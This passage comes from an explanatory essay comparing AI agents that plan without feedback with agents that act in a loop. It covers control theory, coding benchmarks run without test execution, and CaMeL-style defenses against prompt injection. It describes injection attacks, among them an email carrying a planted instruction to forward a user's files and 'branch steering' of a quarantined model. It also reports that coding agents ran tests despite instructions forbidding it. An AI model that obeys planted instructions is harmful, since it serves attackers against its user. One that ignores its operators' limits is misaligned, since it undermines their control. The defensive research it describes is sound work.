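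The penalty can be larger when mistakes do more damage. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also studied a version in which adding an item that doesn't fit loses everything already packed, as when a drone's battery runs out before it returns with its samples. They proved that the gap here is between 2 and 8.47, so the worst penalty is between 50% and 88%.

Checking the remaining room once can recover some of that loss. In the all-or-nothing version, a single check can multiply the expected value of the best fixed plan by up to 1.69. In some cases, a packer who checks after every item still earns at least 1.18 times as much as one who checks only once. Barak and Talgam-Cohen give prompting a language model as an example of a check that takes time and money, and they consider a few well-chosen checks a sensible compromise.

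These limits don't carry over to agents in general. In the original knapsack problem, a bad choice stops the packing but leaves the earlier items safe. In the 50-step task with unsafe repetition, the agent that can retry succeeds more than 11 times as often as the blind plan. That ratio keeps growing as the task gets longer, and no fixed bound applies to tasks like this.

The knapsack problem also shows why counting paths can exaggerate how hard it is to write a branching plan. Dean and colleagues describe a case with equal numbers of two types of item. For 20 items, the best policy would have at least 184,756 endpoints when drawn as a decision tree. Yet the whole policy is to pack a type A item when the remaining room is an odd number and a type B item when it is even, as long as both types last. A planner that found this rule could write it in a few lines of code.

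### How much one observation can help

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, approached the problem through uncertainty. They measured uncertainty about a system's state X by its entropy, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss that nobody has seen has an entropy of one bit, and ten independent unknowns with even odds have ten bits. A controller that moves the system to a more predictable state reduces its entropy. If ΔH is the reduction and C is the controller's choice of action, then

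ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(open loop) + I(X; C)

The last term, the mutual information between X and C, measures how much information about the starting state the controller has learned and used in its choice. Each bit the controller learns can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed without looking. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies that the open-loop term is the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, because a controller that has looked faces a narrower range of states than before.

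Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it. A checkbox for email notifications works this way. Suppose an agent has to switch notifications off, and the box is equally likely to be ticked or empty. Without looking, it has a 50% chance of ending with the right setting whether or not it clicks. If it looks first, it always succeeds. Looking gives it one bit of information, which lets it remove one bit of uncertainty, the most the formula allows. If its view of the box were wrong one time in ten, it would learn only 0.53 bits and end with the wrong setting 10% of the time.

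If a click reverses the notification setting, the agent has to check the current setting before turning notifications off. It wouldn't need to look if it had a command that turned them off whatever the current setting. Touchette and Lloyd make the general point that a controller needs no information if its actions can bring different starting states to the same end state. How much an ideal planner loses without feedback therefore depends on its tools as well as on what it doesn't know.

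The formula doesn't predict how often an agent will succeed. An agent that always pays the wrong account leaves no uncertainty about where the money goes, and most of the information on a web page is irrelevant to the task. The formula also covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit. The formula doesn't count the influence that earlier measurements can have on later actions.

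### Memorised Atari games

An experiment with video games shows how quickly a plan that needs no feedback can stop working. The Arcade Learning Environment lets AI systems play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. In the original version, almost every game was deterministic, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produced the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program called the Brute that exploited this. It recorded every sequence of moves it had tried, repeated the best one, and occasionally made a random move to look for a better sequence.

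They compared it with learning systems such as DQN, an early deep-learning agent that chooses its moves from the screen image. They then added "sticky actions", which meant that at each time step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous move instead of making the new one. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
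|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but did badly on the other three. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring method, it beat the best learning system on 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 96% on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely changed.

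This is only an indirect test of feedback. The Brute did record what happened after each move, but it treated every history as a separate case. Once the game involved chance, it rarely met the same history twice and couldn't apply what it had learned to a similar one. Its loss therefore came from both the lack of a useful response to the screen and an inability to generalise.

The Brute had also gathered a huge amount of feedback while building its plan. A developer who records a working sequence of clicks on a website and replays it later does something similar. The recording will work as long as the site behaves exactly the same way.

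According to Machado and colleagues, varying only the start of the game wasn't enough to defeat methods like the Brute, because everything after the start remained deterministic. Such a program can presumably memorise a separate sequence for each of a few starting points, much as a branching plan can allow for a few unknowns. Chance at every step creates too many histories to memorise. Sticky actions later became the default in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for research on such agents.

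### Why real agents depart from the ideal

Real agents fall short of the best that their designs allow. If L(open) and L(closed) are the shortfalls of a real open-loop agent and a real closed-loop agent, then

measured penalty = ideal penalty + L(open) − L(closed)

An experiment will therefore understate the value of feedback if the closed-loop agent uses it badly, and overstate it if the open-loop planner writes bad plans. The measured penalty for planning without feedback can even be negative, as it was when the agents that acted before checking the state did worse than offline planners.

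The best closed-loop strategy is at least as good as the best fixed plan, but it is much harder to find. For a small task with ten states, ten actions and four steps, Atanasov counts 10⁴ fixed plans and 10³¹ closed-loop strategies.

Feedback can also make a real model worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for long tasks, leaving them only to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. This effect can affect a closed-loop agent that keeps its full history, but not a planner that finishes before the first action, because that planner never sees the execution errors.

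Many robots that learn by imitating people predict a short run of actions, called a chunk, and perform it without using new observations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that medium-length chunks tend to work better than very short or very long ones. By contrast, in reinforcement learning and in model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the robot, the best systems use new observations as often as they can.

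*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why chunks work. A small error can take an imitating robot into a position that its training didn't cover, where its next prediction is worse, and the errors can grow exponentially. If the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out without correction, performing a long enough chunk prevents this growth. This explanation is not settled, and *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) lists rivals, including the possibility that chunks help because the robot sees too little of its own past to imitate people properly.

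Bad plans push the measured penalty in the other direction. In *VLCP* (2026), a model that could see the scene wrote control code for a simulated robot arm. The code reacted to the situation at every step, which made it a branching plan. The robot completed 35.1% of its tasks when the model rewrote the code every 50 steps, but almost none when the model wrote it only once, at the start. The tasks, the model and the information about object positions were the same in both cases. An ideal programmer with enough space could have put all the necessary reactions into the first version, but the model rarely succeeded unless it could see how its code was doing and rewrite it.

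## Writing software with and without running the code

Agents can get feedback more easily and reliably when writing software than in any other kind of work. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Neither depends on the model's assessment of its own work, and mistakes do no harm as long as the agent works on a copy of the code.

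Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer record has no date. The agent finds the function that reads dates, changes it to return an empty value when there is no date, and runs the tests. One test fails because the program can't compare an empty value with a date. The error message points to a line in another file, where the program sorts the records. The agent edits that line so that undated records come last, and the tests pass when it runs them again.

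An agent that couldn't run the code might still have fixed both files, but it would have had to look for every place that uses the date. All the necessary facts were in the code, and a model can often work out what a program will do by reading it. In that respect, fixing a bug is more like the block puzzles than like paying the plumber. An ideal programmer with access to all the files would seldom need to run anything, so the penalty for not running the code depends largely on how well a real model reasons about it.

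### Four ways to fix a bug

SWE-bench tests agents on real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the developers resolved the problem. It has to produce a patch, or set of changed lines, that passes tests the agent doesn't see. Most researchers use SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that people have screened, or the 300-task SWE-bench Lite.

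Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2023, used a search program to pick out relevant files and had a model write a single patch from them. The model couldn't run anything or open other files, so the patch was a blind plan. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent, which put the model in a closed loop with commands for searching, viewing, editing and running code. The same year, Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues returned to a fixed sequence with Agentless, in which a model narrows down the location of the bug and writes several patches, and ordinary software then tests them and picks one.

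In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) also dropped most of the searching. They used models that accept a million tokens or more, put as much of the code as possible into one prompt, and asked for a patch.

| Design | What the model sees before writing a patch | What running the code contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and a single patch | Files chosen by a search program | Nothing |
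| SWE-agent | Whatever files and command outputs it requests | Results the model can use for its next edit |
| Agentless | Code selected in fixed stages | Tests that help choose a finished patch |
| Long-context model | As much of the code as fits | Tests that help choose a finished patch |

In Agentless and the long-context design, therefore, the model gets no test results, but the software around it uses them. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, each design produced eight patches per task. The software ran existing tests and new ones meant to reproduce the bug, then chose the patch to submit by majority vote. Similar outside checks helped a lot in the puzzle experiments.

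Choosing among patches may not have mattered much for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest long-context model. It solved 50.8% of all 500 tasks with this step and 51% of a random sample of 100 tasks without it.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Jiang and colleagues compared designs that used the same model. Their interactive agent was OpenHands's CodeAct, which works in a loop like SWE-agent's. All scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

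| Model | CodeAct | Agentless | Long-context prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 36.2% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.8% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 45.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 47.8% | 50.8% |

Comparing scores from different models can give the wrong answer about whether feedback helps. GPT-4o scored 6.2 points higher in Agentless than in CodeAct, but Claude in CodeAct beat GPT-4o in Agentless by 21.8 points, which on its own would seem to strongly favor feedback.

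Comparisons within a row have problems too. CodeAct made one attempt at each task, while the other designs chose from eight patches. Jiang and colleagues also adapted Agentless to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which raised its score from 11% to 32%, and CodeAct might have improved if they had adapted it too. Claude did much better in the loop. Its context window was too small for most of the repositories, but when Gemini 1.5 Pro chose six files for it to work from, it solved 48.6% of the tasks, 9.4 points below its CodeAct score.

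The long-context approach cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) describes how single-shot patches from very long prompts can go wrong even when the prompt is certain to contain the relevant files.

All these scores are now out of date. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that SWE-agent once gained 10.7 points from its special commands over a plain command line, but that a successor with about 100 lines of code and only a command line has since passed 74% on SWE-bench Verified. In the paper's own experiments with newer agents, changing the tools moved success rates by less than 3 points. Every version could run code, so these figures measure the effect of the choice of tools, not the value of feedback.

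The benchmark has also become less useful. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop relying on it. OpenAI had examined the tasks that its models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The company also warned that some of the problems and answers had appeared in models' training data.

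OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation.

Memorised answers make the penalty especially hard to measure. A model that remembers the developers' fix gains little from running the tests, so removing feedback will appear to do less harm than it would on a new bug.

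### Turning off execution

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with and without the ability to run the project's code, keeping the agent, the model and the tasks the same. They used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. The restricted agents could still search, read and edit files, but their instructions told them not to run tests, and the software each project depends on was missing.

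| Agent and model | Tasks | With execution | Without execution | Penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 64% | 63% | 1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 67% | 64% | 3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 73% | 74% | −1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 75% | 73% | 2 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 6% | 7% | −1 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 14% | 13% | 1 |

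The two commercial agents scored an average of 1.25 points lower without execution, or about 2% of their score with it. Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without execution and took about half as long.

Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task despite the ban, and about half of those attempts gave a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked, and Claude Code solved 63%. That is a penalty of 4 points, or 6%, and is probably the better figure for this agent.

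None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out a larger loss. Of the Verified tasks, Claude Code solved nine only with execution and six only without it, which is compatible with a true loss of up to 10 points when execution is removed.

Lin and colleagues argue that memorisation doesn't explain the small penalty, since Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This argument is weak because the Verified tasks come from the original 2023 benchmark, and the bugs in it were already fixed in public repositories. Their better evidence is that Claude Code wrote the same patch in both conditions only 24% of the time, and Codex only 1%, so the agents weren't simply reproducing a memorised answer.

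### A larger penalty

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports bigger losses for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents could read and edit the repository but couldn't run Python or tests. The scores cover all 500 Verified tasks and SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in other programming languages.

| Model | Verified, with and without execution | Penalty | Multilingual, with and without execution | Penalty |
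|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2%, 69.5% | 10.7 points (13%) | 74.1%, 57.2% | 16.9 points (23%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.3%, 56.9% | 14.4 points (20%) | 64.3%, 50.7% | 13.6 points (21%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6%, 59.4% | 10.2 points (15%) | 54.7%, 44.3% | 10.4 points (19%) |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 62.2%, 57.7% | 4.5 points (7%) | 44.1%, 42.2% | 1.9 points (4%) |

Ludwig and colleagues trained their own model, SWE-Hero-32B, on 300,000 examples of agents working without running code, followed by only 13,000 examples of agents running it. This training may explain why the model loses less than the others when it can't run code. But it also has the lowest scores when it can, so it may just make less use of test results.

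The other three models' penalties could be somewhat inflated if their scores with execution came from their developers' own tests, because differences in the agent software would then account for part of the gap. Ludwig and colleagues list a second Multilingual score for MiniMax-M2.5 with execution, using different agent software. That score is 68.3% instead of 74.1%, which would reduce the penalty from 17 points to 11.

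In a third experiment, *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) kept file searches and edits real but had another language model predict the output whenever the agent ran code. An agent using MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the Verified tasks with real output and between 55.2% and 60.2% with predicted output, depending on the predictor. That is a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points, or 12% to 19% in relative terms.

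The predictors' input included the correct fix, which no real agent would have. Even so, when MiniMax-M2.1 itself predicted the output, the score was 12 points lower than with real execution. This suggests that models can't yet predict the results of their actions well enough to do without the real ones. But a wrong prediction can mislead an agent, so the score might have dropped less if the agent had received no output at all.

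For fixing bugs like these, a reasonable estimate is that agents lose 1 to 14 points when they can't run the code, or 2% to 20% of their score with execution. Commercial agents may be near the lower end, but the evidence for that comes from 200 tasks and two models. The larger losses were measured on more tasks and averaged over three runs, but it is less certain that only the feedback changed.

In all three experiments, the agents chose which files to read and saw their contents before deciding what to do next, so neither end of this range measures the penalty for a fully open-loop agent. Because these agents still read files, banning them from running tests would do little to protect them from instructions planted in a comment. Protection would also require hiding the files' text from the planner, which none of these experiments did.

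### Tests that miss the bug

The penalty in Lin and colleagues' study was small partly because the feedback was poor. SWE-bench agents don't see the tests used to grade them. They can run the project's existing tests, which usually pass despite the bug, or write new ones. If a model misunderstands the bug report, it will probably write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

Many failures fit this description. Claude Code failed some tasks both with and without execution. In 81% of those where it tested its patch, the patch passed the agent's own tests at least once. For Codex, the figure was 100%. Both agents edited the code only once in more than half their attempts, whether or not they could run it, so the test results often led to no further change.

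Lin and colleagues didn't find that execution helped more with harder bugs. When the developers' fix changed four or more separate parts of the code, Claude Code solved six of 13 tasks without execution and three with it. They suggest that long test outputs may distract the model from the larger problem, though a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

Lin and colleagues also tried limiting the number of test runs. OpenCode did best when its instructions allowed only one, solving 14% of the Lite tasks compared with 6% when it had no limit. They attribute this to a single well-chosen run, but their records show that OpenCode ignored the limit and tried to run tests about 13 times per task. The instruction may have helped for some other reason, since it also made the agent more likely to submit a patch.

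Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed only the instructions about writing new tests. When they discouraged agents from writing them, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 304 of the 500 Verified tasks instead of 317, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 291 instead of 300. Neither drop was statistically significant, and Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens. When they encouraged GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The agents discouraged from writing tests could still run existing tests and short pieces of code, so they lost only one source of feedback.

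Better tests seem to help more. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one model to write tests and another to revise its own patches in response. The second model scored 68.3% on SWE-bench Verified before revising and 72.6% after. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on 26 tasks in C++, a compiled language. The best configuration solved 45.2% in the first round and 61.5% within two, with test feedback in between. Some of both gains may come simply from having another try.

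### Porting Bun to Rust

A bug fix often changes only a few lines, which a model can get right without running them. But if a model wrote a million lines and 99.99% of them were correct, 100 would still be wrong, and a single error can stop a program from compiling.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun shows what an agent can check its work against in a large project. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and it was written in 535,496 lines of a programming language called Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

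The first draft was written almost blind.

Claude translated all 1,448 files from the original code, using a guide that matched Zig patterns with Rust ones, and two other Claude agents reviewed each file before it was added. But Sumner had told the agents not to use the compiler, because dozens of them were working at once and slow commands delayed them all. He writes that none of the code worked at the end of this stage.

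Claude then fixed the compiler errors, got individual commands such as "bun build" running, and kept working until the whole test suite passed. The suite contains about a million checks. It predates the port and tests Bun from the outside, in TypeScript, so the same checks applied to the Zig and Rust versions. That makes it much stronger feedback than a test an agent writes for its own patch.

The reviewing agents looked for mistakes that the compiler missed. They saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled but freed memory that another library was still using, and would then have freed it again. A reviewer spotted the problem, and the fix took one line. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he changed the loop's instructions instead of correcting the code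 by hand.

Nobody attempted the port without a compiler or tests, so it doesn't measure how much an agent loses without them. The failure of the first draft doesn't measure this either, because Claude expected to fix the errors later. The port was also an unusually favourable job, because the old program defined the correct behaviour, and most new software has nothing like it to check against.

Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found Bun 1.4.0 inside it, when the latest public release was 1.3.14.

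## The same separated design on typed tools and on screens

The coding agents that couldn't run tests could still read a project's files and change course in response. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025 to stop prompt injection, gives its planner much less information. The planner reads only the user's request and a description of the tools, then writes a program for the whole task. CaMeL lost little performance in its first tests, which used typed tools such as "send email". Other researchers have since applied the same design to agents that use a mouse, a keyboard and a screen, where it solves far fewer tasks.

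### How CaMeL carries out a plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, shows roughly what CaMeL's planner would write. The program has three steps:

1. Fetch the latest email and store it as "email".
2. Ask a second model to find Bob's address in "email", and store the answer as "address". The answer must have the form of an email address.
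3. Send a reminder about the meeting to "address".

The planner finishes this program before anything opens the mailbox. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs it. At step 2, the interpreter passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which can read untrusted text but has no tools. If someone has planted an instruction in the email to forward the user's files to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can't forward anything and can return only an address.

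That address could still be the attacker's. In 2023, Willison proposed pairing a planner with a quarantined model, and he acknowledges that his version had this flaw. CaMeL deals with it by tracking where each value came from. The interpreter records that "address" came from "email", and that a stranger could have written "email". Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow messages to known contacts and require the user's approval for anyone else.

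The interpreter also tags each value with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A policy is a short function that checks a proposed tool call and the tags on its inputs, then allows or denies the call. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a write-up of the system, describes a policy that allows a calendar invitation if everyone on the guest list may already read the event's details, or if the user named all the guests. An attacker who adds their own address to the list therefore doesn't receive the invitation.

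CaMeL's programs can contain loops and conditions, so they are branching plans. But the original system isn't strictly open loop. When a program stops with an error, the software gives the error message to the planner, which tries again. The planner gets feedback only after such errors. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) criticises these retries because they happen outside the interpreter's checks, even though the error messages depend on data from the failed run.

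### Results with typed tools

The main test of CaMeL was *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Forty of the ordinary tasks involve email, calendars and files, 21 the messaging service Slack, 20 travel bookings and 16 banking. According to Aktagon, CaMeL solved 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, a relative drop of 8%.

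This is a small loss for a planner that never reads an email, partly because of the tasks. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls, ranging from 3.7 for banking to 7.9 for travel. A typical plan had about four branches, only two of which depended on something a model had read. A planner that knows what each tool does can get plans like these right in advance.

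CaMeL's policies can hurt its performance more than the missing feedback does. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each and found that CaMeL solved 37.5% with its policies on, about half its score without them. The planner got equally little feedback in both conditions, so the difference came from the policies. Policies don't have to lower scores this much, since Garby and colleagues' own system enforced policies and scored about as well as CaMeL did without any.

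CaMeL also takes longer. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) measured a running-time overhead of 12.95× for CaMeL on a subset of tasks, compared with 1.63× for their own defence, which keeps the agent's ordinary loop and checks each tool call before it runs. They had an interest in showing that their defence was faster, but the gap is very large.

In a more recent test, task success fell by more than the original 7 points. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used AssetOpsBench, in which one agent divides an industrial maintenance job among four specialists. They gave every agent its own CaMeL planner and interpreter. Success fell by an average of 21.6 points across 112 tasks and five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

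One of these tasks is to list the sensors on a particular cooling unit that could help detect an overheating compressor. The planner's program gets a list of the unit's sensors from one specialist and passes it to another, which picks out the relevant ones. The planner also wrote a fallback that queries the second specialist again, without the list, if its first reply starts with an error message. This works because the planner had the format of an error in advance.

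An ordinary agent can call a tool and then work out how the reply is laid out, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the reply before seeing one, often without information about its layout. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of every tool's output, which they regard as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. CaMeL's developers had done the same for AgentDojo.

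Even with these descriptions, most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Some tasks needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool had replied. In others, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The main agent's program then carried on with the wrong data because the plan didn't include a check for substitutions. A closed-loop agent would at least have had a chance to notice the substitution.

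The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show exactly why the penalty tripled. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not let failed programs run again, whereas the original CaMeL did. Passing work between agents also creates more places where a reply can differ from what the planner expected. It creates a security problem too, because one agent's untrusted data can end up in the instructions it sends to another. Preventing this lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average.

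### From tools to clicks

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to clicks and keystrokes, whose effects depend on what is on the screen. They tested this version on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. They left out CaMeL's policies because a policy can't easily judge a click without knowing what is under the pointer. So none of the losses below come from policies blocking legitimate actions.

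They had the planner organise its programs around three operations, which they call observe, verify and act. Suppose the task is to find this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The request doesn't say whether the browser is open, so the program has to find out:

1. *Observe.* The program asks a quarantined model to describe the screen.
2. *Verify.* It asks a model whether the description fits a condition that the planner predicted, such as "a weather website is open". The answer can be yes, no or unknown.
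3. *Act.* The interpreter follows the matching branch. If the website is open, the program looks for a search box. If only the desktop is visible, it opens the browser first.

To click on something, the program sends a description of it to the quarantined model, which returns coordinates. After the click, the program checks whether the screen has changed. If it hasn't, the program can try a different description or search the page's underlying structure instead of the screenshot.

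All of this makes the plans much longer. Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL's AgentDojo plans with two sets of desktop plans, one written with only general instructions and one with the three operations.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Desktop, general instructions | Desktop, observe–verify–act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
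| Branches that depend on a model's reading | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The extra branches helped. Of 60 tasks, the plans with general instructions solved four at the first attempt, and the observe–verify–act plans solved 25. The shorter plans succeeded mostly on simple jobs such as changing a font size. When an early step went wrong, they usually had no branch for recovering, and the error carried through to the end.

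Foerster and colleagues wrote some of the fallbacks into the planner's instructions, which told it how to close cookie banners and rephrase a failed search for a button, and to explore an open website before leaving it. They had worked out this advice by studying which plans succeeded on OSWorld, so the instructions gave the planner some of the feedback it couldn't get during a run. They write that making the design useful took as much engineering as building an ordinary desktop agent.

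Planted content can still mislead the quarantined model into choosing a branch that suits an attacker, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

### What the OSWorld scores measure

The branching plans' headline score of 57% in five attempts, or 28.4% in one, covers only the 109 tasks that a closed-loop Claude agent had already solved. Tasks that one agent has solved tend to be easier for other agents too, so the score is weak evidence of how the plans would do on the rest of the benchmark.

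In Foerster and colleagues' runs with UI-TARS, a small open model, GPT-5 wrote the plans and UI-TARS read the screen. This setup solved 41.7% of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had previously solved on its own in a closed loop, but only 15.0% of all 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. If the results on those 60 tasks were the same in both counts, it solved 25 of them and 26 of the other 279, or 9%.

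Comparing the designs on all 339 tasks avoids the selection effect. The closed-loop agents' published percentages need a small correction because they count 30 additional tasks as successes, even though those tasks can't be scored automatically. The table leaves those tasks out and gives each design one attempt.

| Design | Planner | Screen reader | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 (32.2%) |
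| Closed loop | UI-TARS | UI-TARS | 60 (17.7%) |
| Branching plan | GPT-5 | UI-TARS | 51 (15.0%) |

The branching plans scored 17 points (53%) below the Claude agent. This is the fairest comparison, because a strong model did the planning in both systems. The weaker screen reader, UI-TARS, probably accounts for little of the gap, since replacing it with Claude made almost no difference on the 60-task set. The branching plans scored only 3 points (15%) below UI-TARS on its own, but that comparison favors the branching design, which had a much stronger planner.

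Foerster and colleagues also report that their design improved small open models' performance by up to 19%, but that figure compares three attempts by the branching plans with one by UI-TARS alone. When each had one attempt and the 30 extra tasks were counted for both, the plans scored 22.0% and UI-TARS 24.4%.

The 53% loss is probably too low, because Foerster and colleagues stopped the closed-loop agents after 15 steps to save time and money. An agent that needs 20 clicks to finish a spreadsheet fails under this limit even if it is doing well. Claude's published score with 50 steps is 58.1%. If that score also counts the 30 extra tasks as successes, Claude completed about 54% of the other 339. The branching plans are 39 points below that, a loss of 72%. On a desktop, the design therefore seems to lose between 53% and 72% of the closed-loop score. The models are more than a year old, and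 newer ones might change both scores.

The results also varied a lot between programs. With three attempts, the branching plans solved 10 of 18 tasks in the code editor VS Code, but only 6 of 46 in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program and 11 of 100 tasks that involved several programs. VS Code may have been easier because it has keyboard shortcuts and text settings that a model can memorize in training. With tasks that involve several programs, the planner has more states to anticipate.

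Repeated attempts helped because the planner wrote a new program each time. With five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12 of 17 tasks, the most of nine planners. It solved only three on the first attempt, fewer than Grok-4 or Gemini 3 Pro. Its advantage depended on trying several different plans. Some of the other planners kept writing similar plans, so their later attempts added little.

Planning in advance didn't save tokens here either. On the same 17 tasks, the branching design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the agent without it. The planner accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40 bill, mostly because it wrote long programs.

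### A plan that the agent can ignore

Websites allow a more direct comparison of the two interfaces, because an agent can often reach the same information by clicking or by calling a function. But in comparisons of web agents, "planning in advance" can mean something much weaker than an open loop.

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, compared a step-by-step agent with a "full-plan-in-advance" agent on all 812 WebArena tasks, using GPT-4o-mini for both. The step-by-step agent solved 38.41% of the tasks and the full-plan agent 36.29%, a difference of about 2 percentage points, or 6% in relative terms.

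The planning agent was a closed-loop agent with a plan in its prompt. It saw the first page before it wrote the plan, then chose each action from the plan and the current page. The result therefore suggests only that such a plan didn't help GPT-4o-mini, and it doesn't measure how much removing feedback hurts performance.

The success rates are also hard to trust. In the same results table, neither agent scores above 13% on any of the five kinds of site, so their averages can't be 36% or 38%. Shahnovsky and Dror say that planning improved results on the shopping site, but the table shows a fall from 5% to 2.5%.

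In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The plan was to enter the two universities, press "Go" and note the walking time, but the map site shows driving directions unless the user selects "Foot". The plan was apparently written as if the site showed every mode of travel at once. A person who completed the same task noticed the setting and changed it. Across all tasks, the planning agent took 20 steps on average and the step-by-step agent took 15, while people needed about eight.

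### Compiling web tasks into programs

In November 2026, several of the researchers who had argued against using ReAct on the web published a working version of their alternative, called Baya, in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Baya's planner writes a Python program without seeing the live website, and separate software runs the program.

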